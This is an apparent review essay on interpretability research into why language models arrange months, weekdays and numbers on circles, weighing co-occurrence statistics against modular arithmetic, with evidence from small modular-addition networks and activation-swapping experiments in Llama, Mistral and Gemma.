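Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, recorded the hidden state at the month, and plotted the results beside the theory's predictions and the Wikipedia vectors. All three show the ring and similar patterns of inner products. A small transformer from the autoencoder paper also placed the months in order around a circle, but it was trained to predict which words had already appeared in the text. That task is close to learning co-occurrence directly, so the result shows that the architecture doesn't prevent the circle from forming, but it provides less evidence about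 ordinary language models.

When the researchers gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of line with the others at every layer. With the longer prompt, the distortion faded through the layers. Gemma used the context to identify "May" as a month, which a word embedding can't do because it has one fixed vector per spelling. Karkada and colleagues list this among the limits of their theory.

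In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) connect corpus statistics more directly to what happens inside a transformer. For each attention head, they measured the average attention from one kind of token to another over a corpus, and they call the resulting table the head's mean field. Starting from the model's input embeddings, they used only these averages and the model's weights to predict, layer by layer, the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

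They compared this with two simpler predictions. One replaced average attention with co-occurrence counts, taken within five words on either side. The other left out the context altogether and ran each token through the model almost on its own. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and true average vectors, after centering and averaged over layers:

| Prediction based on | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
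|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| No context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, co-occurrence came closer to average attention than any other substitute the researchers tried. Adler and colleagues suggest that this is why co-occurrence appears to influence the geometry of real models so strongly. But much of the accuracy is present without any context, and co-occurrence recovers about a third of the improvement from average attention in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma. The low figure for Qwen may mean little, because numerical instability in the first layer affects that model's predictions. Adler and colleagues conclude that text statistics alone can't fully explain the geometry, since each layer keeps reshaping it.

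This experiment also does not show how the circle originates. It starts with the embeddings of a trained model, which may already contain the circle, and uses attention patterns the model learned in training. It therefore tests how the geometry develops from layer to layer, but not what produced the embeddings. The tokens it covers are frequent tokens in general, rather than months or weekdays specifically.

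Adler and colleagues' results on training are more relevant to the question. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and public snapshots from throughout training. At each snapshot, they replaced the output of the attention heads with a prediction based on average attention, adjusted for which tokens were in the text but not for their order. They did this at the positions of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about 65% of the text.

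For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text, even though the models were learning quickly. Their loss fell by more than three nats in this period, so the typical probability they gave to the correct next token rose more than twentyfold. The difference began to grow at around step 128, after about 270 million tokens, and increased sharply up to steps 1,000 to 2,000. That is when Pythia models develop induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. The timing was the same in all three model sizes.

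This supports the order of events that Karkada and colleagues propose, in which simple statistics come first. But it doesn't show that the model learned only from pair counts in those early steps. A model that ignores word order can still combine "two" and "Monday" to predict "Wednesday", because the rule depends on which words are present and hardly at all on their order. The model seems unlikely to have learned date arithmetic after so little training, but replacing attention with an order-blind substitute can't rule that out.

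## Can arithmetic alone produce the circle?

To test whether date arithmetic could produce the circle without help from co-occurrence, we need networks that learn a cyclic rule from data whose pair counts contain no cycle. Researchers have trained many such networks on modular addition, mostly to study how networks compute, because the problem is small and its answers are known.

### Training on sums and nothing else

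The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to output a + b mod n. Each number is an arbitrary symbol with its own vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. All n² pairs are equally frequent, as in the balanced week. Any cyclic order that appears in the vectors must therefore come from the addition rule.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues set n to 113 and trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They tested it on the rest. Random sampling leaves the pair counts somewhat uneven, but not in a cyclic pattern. The network soon memorised the training sums, but its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delay grokking.

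By the end of training, the embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later layers used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency places the 113 numbers around a different circle, and none of the five circles follows counting order. At frequency 14, for instance, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network uses these circles. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/n, and its vector holds the cosine and sine of that angle. The network then combines the two inputs with the standard identities for a sum of angles:

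cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

Here x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b. For "five days after Thursday" at frequency 1, with Thursday as 3, Thursday's coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) and those of 5 are (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give (0.62, 0.78), which are Tuesday's coordinates.

The last layer gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

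which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The same identities turn this score into a weighted sum of the two coordinates just computed, so a single linear layer can produce it for every c at once.

One circle is enough for the days of the week, where the correct day scores 1 and the best wrong day scores 0.62. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.998, so a small error could change the answer. Adding the scores from several circles widens the gap, because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another. If the network's five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one only 2.6. That wrong answer is 16 away from the correct one rather than next to it.

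There is strong evidence that the network computes this way. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of the five cosine scores explains 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The circles are therefore part of the computation, which a plot alone could not establish.

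### The Pizza algorithm

The rotation algorithm has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, but layers that only add and apply ReLU can't do it directly. To study a network without usable attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights were constant. They set n to 59 and trained on 80% of the pairs. Both networks learned circles. The main circles in the constant-attention network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44, but the network seemed to use them differently.

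Zhong and colleagues call the rotation algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two vectors. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 3 lies in the direction of half past two, which is half the angle of the answer, 5. The midpoint of 8 and 9 lies towards half past eight, and 8 + 9 is also 5 on a clock. These two directions are exactly opposite, so the network has to treat opposite directions as the same and then double the angle. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is

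|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When the two inputs are opposite each other, the first factor is zero, so the product is the same for every possible answer. For example, the midpoints of 12 and 6 and of 1 and 7 are both at the centre of the clock face, although the answers are 6 and 8. Other circles can compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network solved 32.8% of the sums with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

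After isolating each circle, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The ordinary transformer's accuracy didn't depend on the distance between a and b, which fits the Clock.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and ran PCA on each group's inputs, including in the trained models that Zhong and colleagues published. The supposed Clock and Pizza networks both showed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, with over 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

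This dispute matters little for the origin of the circle, because both accounts begin with numbers on circles. It matters more for inferring an algorithm from a circle. Even in a one-layer network that only does modular addition, researchers who agree that the network represents numbers on circles still disagree about how it adds them.

### Arithmetic does not always give a circle

Despite these examples, training on modular addition does not reliably produce circles. When Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers, varying the strength of attention and the width, only 34% of the successful ones had circular embeddings. Among transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were 10%, 12% and 6%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the two-dimensional circle as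 a robust regularity across a series of earlier studies.

These low figures partly reflect a strict definition. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if, on average, 99.5% of the power in each of its first four principal components belonged to a single frequency. A component that mixed two frequencies would lower the score, even if each frequency formed a perfect circle in some other plane. But the strict definition does not easily explain the lines and looping curves, and all the networks in this count solved every test problem.

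A circle also requires the network to use few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier work found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but all of them in one-layer networks without attention. Suppose n is odd and a network gives every frequency the same amplitude. The inner product of two different numbers is then proportional to

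cos(2πd/n) + cos(4πd/n) + … + cos(π(n − 1)d/n) = −½

where d is the difference between them. The result is −½ whatever d is, so every number is equally far from every other. All the circles are present, one per frequency, but no pair of numbers is closer than any other pair and PCA has no reason to pick out a ring. The numbers fill n − 1 dimensions. That is also the arrangement predicted by neural collapse, a theory of how classifiers arrange their categories late in training, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* presents the circle as a departure from it.

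Something must therefore push the network towards a few frequencies, and weight decay is the obvious candidate. In the experiment with 113 numbers, the network had solved the training sums by memorising them within about 1,400 passes, without using the frequencies it ended up with. Over the next 8,000 passes, it increasingly used the circles to compute the sums while the sum of squared weights fell, and then the memorised solution faded. Without weight decay or another such penalty, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised. When the training set included a larger share of the pairs, the delay between memorising and generalising disappeared.

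This resembles the autoencoders in the previous section, which formed a ring of months only when they were forced to use a compact representation. A cyclic rule can produce circles even when pair counts are flat, but only if something pushes the model towards a compact solution rather than a table of memorised answers.

Which frequencies a network learns may be largely luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge from random initial weights by a "lottery ticket mechanism". A lottery ticket is a part of a network that happens to start with favourable weights, which training then strengthens. Zhong and colleagues suggest something similar for their three main circles.

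### Tokenisation decides what the task is

These networks are tiny, and their designers chose the modulus. Fu and colleagues trained far larger models on addition alone, without specifying a modulus. They started from random weights, used 3 billion tokens of sums of the form a + b = c, and computed the loss only on the answer.

The nine-digit sums show why the tokeniser matters, because it splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. Consider

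123,456,789 + 234,867,890 = 358,324,679

To write the last block, the model adds 789 and 890, gets 1,679, and must output 679. The middle block is 456 + 867 plus the carried 1, which is 1,324, so the output is 324. Each block therefore requires modular addition, even though ordinary addition never wraps around.

The models also used the same vectors for reading numbers and for scoring possible answers, so training them to separate the right answer from the other 999 directly changes the embeddings. Any wave whose period divides 1,000 repeats a whole number of times in the cycle. Since 1,000 is 2³ × 5³, these periods include 2, 5 and 10, which is consistent with the near-perfect probe scores for these models. Fu and colleagues also found sharp peaks at the expected frequencies, and the results were nearly identical under two optimisers, AdamW and Muon.

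In the single-token sums, by contrast, a, b and the answer were all below 1,000. There are about 500,000 such problems, and the models went through them roughly 1,000 times. The sum 456 + 367 = 823 is correct modulo 1,000, modulo 1,111 and with no modulus at all. The optimiser and the random seed therefore determine which frequencies the models learn, and the remainder probes stayed near chance.

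Fu and colleagues also tested for the ring directly by training a probe to project each number onto a circle with ten equally spaced positions, one for each last digit. Guessing would place 10% of numbers correctly. The probe placed 84% of held-out numbers correctly in a model trained on long sums, and 11% in a model trained on single-token sums. The 11% result matters because the probe is designed to fit a circle, yet it failed when the embeddings didn't contain one.

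So "addition" isn't specific enough to name a task. Both groups of models learned what people would call addition, but the way the tokeniser split the numbers gave one group a cyclic problem and the other a problem on a line. Tokenisation makes less difference for weekdays, since common day names are usually single tokens and the answers wrap around anyway. But date questions in ordinary text can also be non-cyclic. For example, a model can work out that three days after 4 March is 7 March without any notion of a week.

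The comparison has some weaknesses. The single-token problems exclude sums above 999, so 900 appears only with numbers below 100. Their pair counts therefore vary with the size of the numbers, though not cyclically. The two groups of models also differed in how well they learned. With AdamW, one seed suddenly began to solve unseen single-token sums after 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. The weight decay was only 0.01. Nanda and colleagues used 1 and found that lower values delay generalisation. Stronger weight decay might have produced more consistent structure from the single-token sums, though not necessarily with a period of 10.

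But the long sums produced readable remainders even with weak weight decay, so arithmetic can produce cyclic structure without the strong weight decay used in the small networks.

### Detecting a month or measuring an angle

Circles without co-occurrence are a problem for any account that derives geometry from correlations alone. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which presents such an account for months, therefore distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the current token is "January", and a linear classifier can read it. If several of these features form a ring, the explanation lies in their correlations and in the shortage of dimensions. A value-coding feature holds a quantity, such as an angle or a coordinate, and a linear regression can read it:

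v ≈ w · h + b

where h is the model's hidden state, w a fixed direction and b a constant. A network that needs both the cosine and the sine of an angle stores two such values, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. This circle doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions, because it is just what the two values look like when plotted together.

In a second example, the researchers trained a small network to predict the direction from one city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle, using the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the pair counts gave no information about where the cities were. The simplest way to find the direction is to store each city's coordinates and subtract one city's from the other's, and the network apparently did something close to that. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted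 the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

The researchers also trained their own network on addition modulo 113. It still solved 94% of the problems when they kept only the value-coding directions in its embeddings, but only 3% when they removed those directions. The map network scored 93% and 22% under the same interventions.

The researchers propose determining which kind of feature lies behind a shape by checking whether the shape matches the correlations in the data. The city map and the modular circles don't match, so they must be value codes. A match, however, is inconclusive. The ring of months matches the correlations, but it would also match if a model stored the angle of each month for date arithmetic and the months happened to co-occur cyclically as well. The researchers leave such realistic cases to future work.

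The definitions of presence-coding and value-coding don't settle the question either, because they describe what a probe can read, and a ring satisfies both. If the seven weekdays lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can separate any one corner from the other six, so a linear classifier can detect each day. A linear regression can also read the cosine and sine of each day's angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

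We also can't easily repeat the held-out city test with weekdays. Predicting held-out cities is meaningful when there are 1,000 cities, but there are only seven average weekday vectors. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a linear map can almost always fit any seven values exactly, even random ones. We learn more from interventions, because they test whether the model's answers depend on the angle.

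### Is a task just more data?

One objection is that the task and the data don't offer separate explanations for the circles. A language model learns date arithmetic only as a regularity in text, and the modular-addition networks also learned only from a list of examples, so their circles too would come from the statistics of the data.

The objection is partly correct. Let P(a, b, c) be the frequency of start day a, offset b and answer c in the balanced corpus of sentences such as "two days after Monday is Wednesday". Moving both day names forward by one gives "two days after Tuesday is Thursday", which is equally common. The same holds for every shift s, so P(a + s, b, c + s) = P(a, b, c). The task symmetry of the week is therefore also a symmetry of the data, if we count words three at a time.

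But the difference doesn't disappear when we describe it this way. It becomes a difference between pairwise and third-order statistics, and these are separate properties of a corpus. In the balanced corpus, the co-occurrence measure M is zero for every pair of days. All the eigenvalues from the previous section are then zero as well, and the theory of word embeddings predicts no circle. The three-way table, by contrast, contains the whole rule:

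P(a, b, c) = (1/n³) Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

The sum is n when c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so each true combination has probability 1/n² and each false one has probability 0. Every term after the first is the rotation algorithm's score at one frequency. The networks that add by rotation in effect use only a few terms of this series, which is enough to give the correct answer the highest score.

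All the terms have equal weight, whereas the pair counts in the worked example of the week gave more weight to frequency 1. Equal weighting fits the apparently arbitrary choice of frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It also means that balanced arithmetic can produce a circle but gives no reason to expect calendar order.

Third-order statistics also require a different kind of computation. As Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out, no linear classifier can solve modular addition. Suppose a model scores each answer c by adding an entry from a table indexed by a and c to an entry from a table indexed by b and c. Across all n² problems, the scores of the correct answers use every entry in both tables exactly once. So do the scores of the answers that are one too high. The two totals are therefore equal, and the correct answer can't score highest on every problem. The network has to combine a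 and b before it scores the answer, whether by multiplying or by taking absolute values, which isn't necessary for a regularity between two words.

Researchers can also change either kind of statistic without changing the other, by swapping or balancing the offsets as described earlier. If the two explanations were the same, these changes would have to give the same result.

A task specifies one thing that the distribution of the text does not, which is where the loss is computed. Fu and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers to their sums, but they could have trained on the same text with the loss on every token, or on the first number alone. Each choice would change how representing the numbers helps the model reduce its loss. A model could learn statistics of any order from the corpus, and the training objective influences which of them are useful for that purpose.

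Equating the task with third-order statistics also simplifies in the other direction, because not every pattern among three words is arithmetic. The list "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" makes Thursday a likely next word, and a model can memorize such lists. A corpus could therefore have strong third-order patterns among the days but no date sums, so an experiment on the task has to change the specific rule that links the offset to the answer.

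## Does a language model use the circle to do date arithmetic?

The task explanation would be most convincing if language models added days by rotating around the circle, as the small networks trained on modular addition do. The circle would then help them do the task, which would easily explain why training produces it. Researchers have tested whether language models add days this way by altering the models' activations and checking how the answers change.

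### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues ran such tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using their date problems, such as "Two days from Monday is". They changed only the activation at "Monday" to try to make the model answer as if the prompt had named a different day.

They first collected one layer's activations at the day's token across all 49 weekday prompts. They kept the five largest principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its point on the calendar circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the two circle coordinates to Thursday's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, which removed any other trace of Monday from that token. The model then finished its computation as usual. They did the same for the 144 month problems.

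They measured the effect as the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. A negative average therefore means that the new answer scored higher on average. For comparison, they also replaced the whole activation, or only its five largest components, with values from a prompt that named Thursday. In a third comparison, they replaced the activation with the average.

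In the early layers, changing the two circle coordinates had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than replacing five components. The second comparison is slightly unfair because the five-component swap left the rest of Monday's activation in place. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt, so later changes to the activation at the day token have little effect.

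The probe was fitted to these prompts, so it might have found a useful plane other than the one discovered with sparse autoencoders. The researchers therefore repeated the weekday test in Mistral with the autoencoder's plane. At layer 8, the average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. The autoencoder's plane also worked at layer 6 without refitting (−2.32), but the ordinary layer 8 probe had no effect there (0.03).

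Finally, they moved Mistral's activation to positions that no day occupies, from the center of the circle out to twice its radius. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

These experiments are good evidence that the plane of the circle encodes the day and that later layers use it, but they don't show that later layers rotate anything. If the model instead looked up a number for each day and did ordinary addition, its answer would still depend on the day named in the prompt, so moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's would still change the answer. The test with unoccupied positions could also give the same result if the model treated each position as the nearest day. To distinguish rotation from lookup, we have to examine the place where the model combines the day with the offset.

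### Six months after August is 14

Feucht and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and also gave it ordinary sums of numbers up to 100.

The model's errors gave a first clue. If January and Monday both count as 1, the sum of the starting point and the offset either stays within the cycle or passes its end once or twice. Accuracy falls with each pass:

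| Task | No wrap-around | One wrap-around | Two wrap-arounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

A circle has no break between December and January, so a model that did date arithmetic by rotating around it should do equally well on "four months after November" and "four months after January". Feucht and colleagues take the drop in performance on sums that cross the end of the year as a sign that the first month keeps a special status.

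However, this is the weakest part of their evidence. Problems that pass December also have larger offsets. Among the 144 month problems with offsets of 1 to 12, the average offset is 8.3 when the answer passes December and 4.3 when it doesn't. The drop in accuracy is also much smaller in the individual answers that Engels and colleagues list, where Llama 3 8B solved 77 of the 78 problems that pass December. The accuracies that Feucht and colleagues report imply that Llama-3.1-8B solved about 52 of the same 78. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, and Engels and colleagues counted only month names as possible answers. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm the model uses.

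Causal tests give stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which finds a few directions in the activations that carry one piece of information. The method trains these directions so that swapping only the part of the activation that lies along them between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December.

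At the last token of the prompt, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 18, a block of neurons that processes each position separately, seems to combine the starting month and the offset. Just before this block, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time and swapping the offset 98%. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer itself now worked 85% of the time. The same layer was decisive for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

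If the model rotated around the calendar circle, that circle should be present where the calculation happens. Circular probes found it at the month's own token across the layers, but at the last token they didn't reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. Their failure to find one earlier is not conclusive on its own, because the probes covered only the five largest principal components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the answer's circle at layer 25 only after subtracting what the day and the offset each explained separately. The probes could have missed a similarly faint circle at layer 18.

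Swapping activations between tasks is more informative. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer part of the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 (6 + 8). Across month problems, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by a hundred, such as 114, and it never wrote a month. Problems with sums of 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. A circle with twelve positions can't represent that difference, because 9 and 21 fall on the same point.

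The reverse swap also worked. Swapping the sum from "6+8=" into a month prompt made the model answer February. These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three kinds of date and time problem, and for months the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

The swaps also help explain the wrap-around errors. The model often fails on "twenty months after October", but moving its activation into an addition prompt can reveal the correct sum, 30. This happened in 63% of the swaps from month problems the model got wrong. In those cases it had added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts sums into months.

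### The number circles

The model uses circles for the addition itself. Goodfire, the interpretability company involved in the research, gives the example of 17 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The number sits at 1 on a circle of period 2, at 2 on one of period 5, at 7 on one of period 10 and at 17 on one of period 100. To add 6 and 8, the model works out the remainder of the sum on each circle, getting 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. A circle of period 20 then separates 14 from 4. This resembles the rotation algorithm, but none of the circles that Feucht and colleagues identified has period 12.

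To find these circles, they trained linear probes only on ordinary sums. They then used the probes to change the sum in date problems. For instance, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, these changes shifted probability to the intended answers. But they had to magnify the circles to ten times their natural size, and the results for individual prompts were noisy. The intervention largely failed for "three months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the magnification.

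The researchers also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP, that write strongly to the directions carrying the answer in ordinary addition. All 16 neurons that met the same threshold for months, and all 15 for weekdays, were among these 28. The next table gives the accuracy after switching off either these neurons or all the others in the same MLP, with date offsets of at most one cycle:

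| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | All others in the MLP off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

So most of what this MLP contributes to the tasks depends on neurons that the tasks share. But 37% on months is still far above chance, so some of the ability comes from elsewhere. It could come from another form of ordinary addition, memorised answers or even rotation.

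The account fits weekdays least well. In the swaps, Monday behaved like 5, while direct changes to the number circles worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The circles they found most relevant to weekdays, with periods 2, 5 and 10, also can't be the whole mechanism. Sums that differ by ten, such as 2 and 12, share a position on all three circles but correspond to different weekdays. Since the model answers 92% of these problems correctly, it must use something else to distinguish such sums.

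### The space between the days

Adding whole days by rotation requires only seven positions on the circle, so gaps between them wouldn't rule out rotation. But if the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity, its behavior should change smoothly as the angle changes.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays in an early layer. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they moved the weekday's activation along this curve in equal steps and measured the effect in a late layer at the end of the sentence.

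The effect changed little near a weekday and rapidly between two weekdays. Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Llama and Mistral also showed a weaker version of the pattern when the researchers moved the activation in other directions, but GPT-2 XL did not.

Part of the pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names. When Gupta and colleagues removed those names from Llama's possible outputs, the jumps became smaller but remained. They acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model uses in practice. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had earlier found smooth changes when they moved activations along the ring, but they intervened near the end of the network, where Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes. Gupta and colleagues attribute this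 to the fewer layers left to amplify or suppress the differences.

The remaining tests, run only on Llama, checked whether points between the days on the ring represent anything. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction that separates "late" from "early" changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents time of day at the weekday token, but apparently not along the ring.

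Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the space either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the center as the two days became more equally likely. When they were equally likely, it was 21 to 27% closer to the center than when one day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues also shifted the weekday activation in date problems from one day to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this produced the correct new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. They shifted the activation by the whole difference between the two days' averages, so the result doesn't isolate the circle as the test by Engels and colleagues did. But it shows that changing the day vector changes the answer in the same model that Feucht and colleagues found doing ordinary addition.

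### The circle as a label

These results are compatible if the circle only identifies the month, and the model turns the month into a number before adding.

The model can't convert a month to a number by reading the circle linearly. The number circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, but odd and even months alternate around the month circle, so no straight line separates them. The model could tell odd from even using the overtones in the month vectors, or a nonlinear layer could work out which it is from the two circle coordinates. Engels and colleagues left only those two coordinates to identify the month, and the model's answers still followed them. So if Llama 3 8B converts months to numbers as its successor does, it must at least be able to use the nonlinear route.

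For a lookup, any arrangement that kept the twelve months distinct could serve as a label, even one that wasn't in calendar order. The seven regions of low sensitivity are also consistent with a lookup, because it can return the same day for slightly different positions.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence against rotation around the calendar circle is fairly strong for months and hours, and weaker for weekdays. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work the same way. Mistral may well use rotation, since the experiments on its circle are compatible with either method. Feucht and colleagues tested only forward addition, so questions such as "what month is four months before July?" could involve a different mechanism.

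### Use is not origin

Even if we knew exactly how a model uses its circle, we wouldn't know what produced it. If the model uses the circle for date arithmetic, changing the circle after training would change the answers, whether co-occurrence or arithmetic had created it. Circles can also exist without being used for date arithmetic, as they do in GPT-2 and in word embeddings.

The model could also have formed the circle to do arithmetic, then stopped using it for adding when a more general method replaced rotation during training. Goodfire suggests that having a limited number of parameters encourages a network to reuse one addition mechanism for several tasks. That could favour such a replacement, although neither Goodfire's account nor the paper includes a test of this during training. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained are a partial precedent, since their memorised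 answers faded after a more compact solution had formed. The circle might survive because it still helps with other predictions, or because nothing in training pushes the model to remove it.

How a model uses the circle still gives some evidence about the circle's origin. If date questions had shaped the month vectors through the addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, they should have made each month's number easy to read from its vector. On a number circle of period 10, November shares a position with January, and December with February, which gives no reason to place December next to January. Feucht and colleagues' findings therefore weaken the most direct version of the task explanation for this model, at least for the circle at the month's own token.

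The later circle, at the last token in layers 22 to 25, could come from converting numbers into month names. To answer correctly, the model has to turn both 2 and 14 into February, which is a cyclic step. But the circle could equally come from the vectors the model uses to score month names as outputs, which co-occurrence might already have arranged in a ring.

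## Which concepts have one symmetry without the other?

Months and weekdays have both data symmetry and task symmetry, but other families of words may have only one. If colours form a ring although people rarely do sums with them, a model doesn't need addition to form a ring. If hours form a ring although the words for them don't co-occur cyclically, it doesn't need cyclic co-occurrence either. The table compares nine families:

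| Words | Co-occurrence pattern | Arithmetic people do | Geometry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Cyclic | Addition that wraps after 12 | Ring with overtones |
| Weekdays | Probably cyclic, apart from the weekend | Addition that wraps after 7 | Ring |
| Hours | Unknown; numerals have many other uses | Addition that wraps after 12 or 24 | No separate ring established |
| Colour hues | Probably cyclic, but unmeasured | Mixing, hardly any addition | Closed loop in hue order |
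| Historical years | Falls with distance, no wrap | Addition and subtraction, no wrap | Open, rippled curve |
| US states | Probably falls with distance on the map | None | Slow waves across the map |
| Celestial objects | Falls with angle in some star guides | None | Sphere with overtones |
| Chords in Bach | Nearly unchanged by transposition and inversion | Transposition, which wraps after 12 semitones | Two rings in order of fifths |
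| Letters | Unknown | Counting forward, no wrap | Code for position, shape unknown |

No concept in the table combines cyclic arithmetic with a co-occurrence pattern known not to be cyclic. Hours come closest, because most text containing numerals isn't about time, so how often "23" and "1" occur together probably reflects their use as ordinary quantities. Feucht and colleagues found no circle of period 12, but they trained their probes on ordinary sums, which were unlikely to reveal a circle of hours. Natural concepts are therefore mainly useful for testing whether circular geometry can arise without cyclic arithmetic.

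### A loop of colours

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied colour names in an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. They took the names from an online survey and put each into a short prompt about an object's colour. Projected onto three principal components, the vectors form a bent loop that runs from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red.

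Before plotting, they removed dull and very bright colours, colours whose names could also mean a fruit or a gemstone, and some other outliers. The remaining colours differed mainly in hue, so the loop shows how the model arranges hues when little else varies.

The colour loop fits the data explanation only if nearby hues co-occur more often than distant ones. That seems likely, but Karkada and colleagues list the colour wheel among their cyclic concepts and measured only months, years and states. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares models with LAB, a colour space that approximates how similar colours look to people. A match with LAB wouldn't separate the explanations, because writers' word choices may also reflect how similar colours look.

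Colour mixing gives hues a task symmetry, although the task isn't addition. On an idealised colour wheel, mixing two nearby hues gives the hue halfway between them, so moving both by the same angle moves the mixture by that angle too. The hue ring is evidence against the claim that models need sums like "two days after Monday" to form one, but some other task could still have contributed to it.

### Sequences that do not wrap around

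People often add and subtract years to work out ages and anniversaries, but the results never wrap around to the start. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, the association between two years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, as it does for months. Unlike the first and last months, however, the first and last years are far apart.

This changes the waves. Put the first year at x = −1 and the last at x = 1, and let the association fade by a factor of about 2.7 over half the period. Solving the equations of Karkada and colleagues for this case gives two leading waves of approximately

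sin(2.03x) and cos(3.29x)

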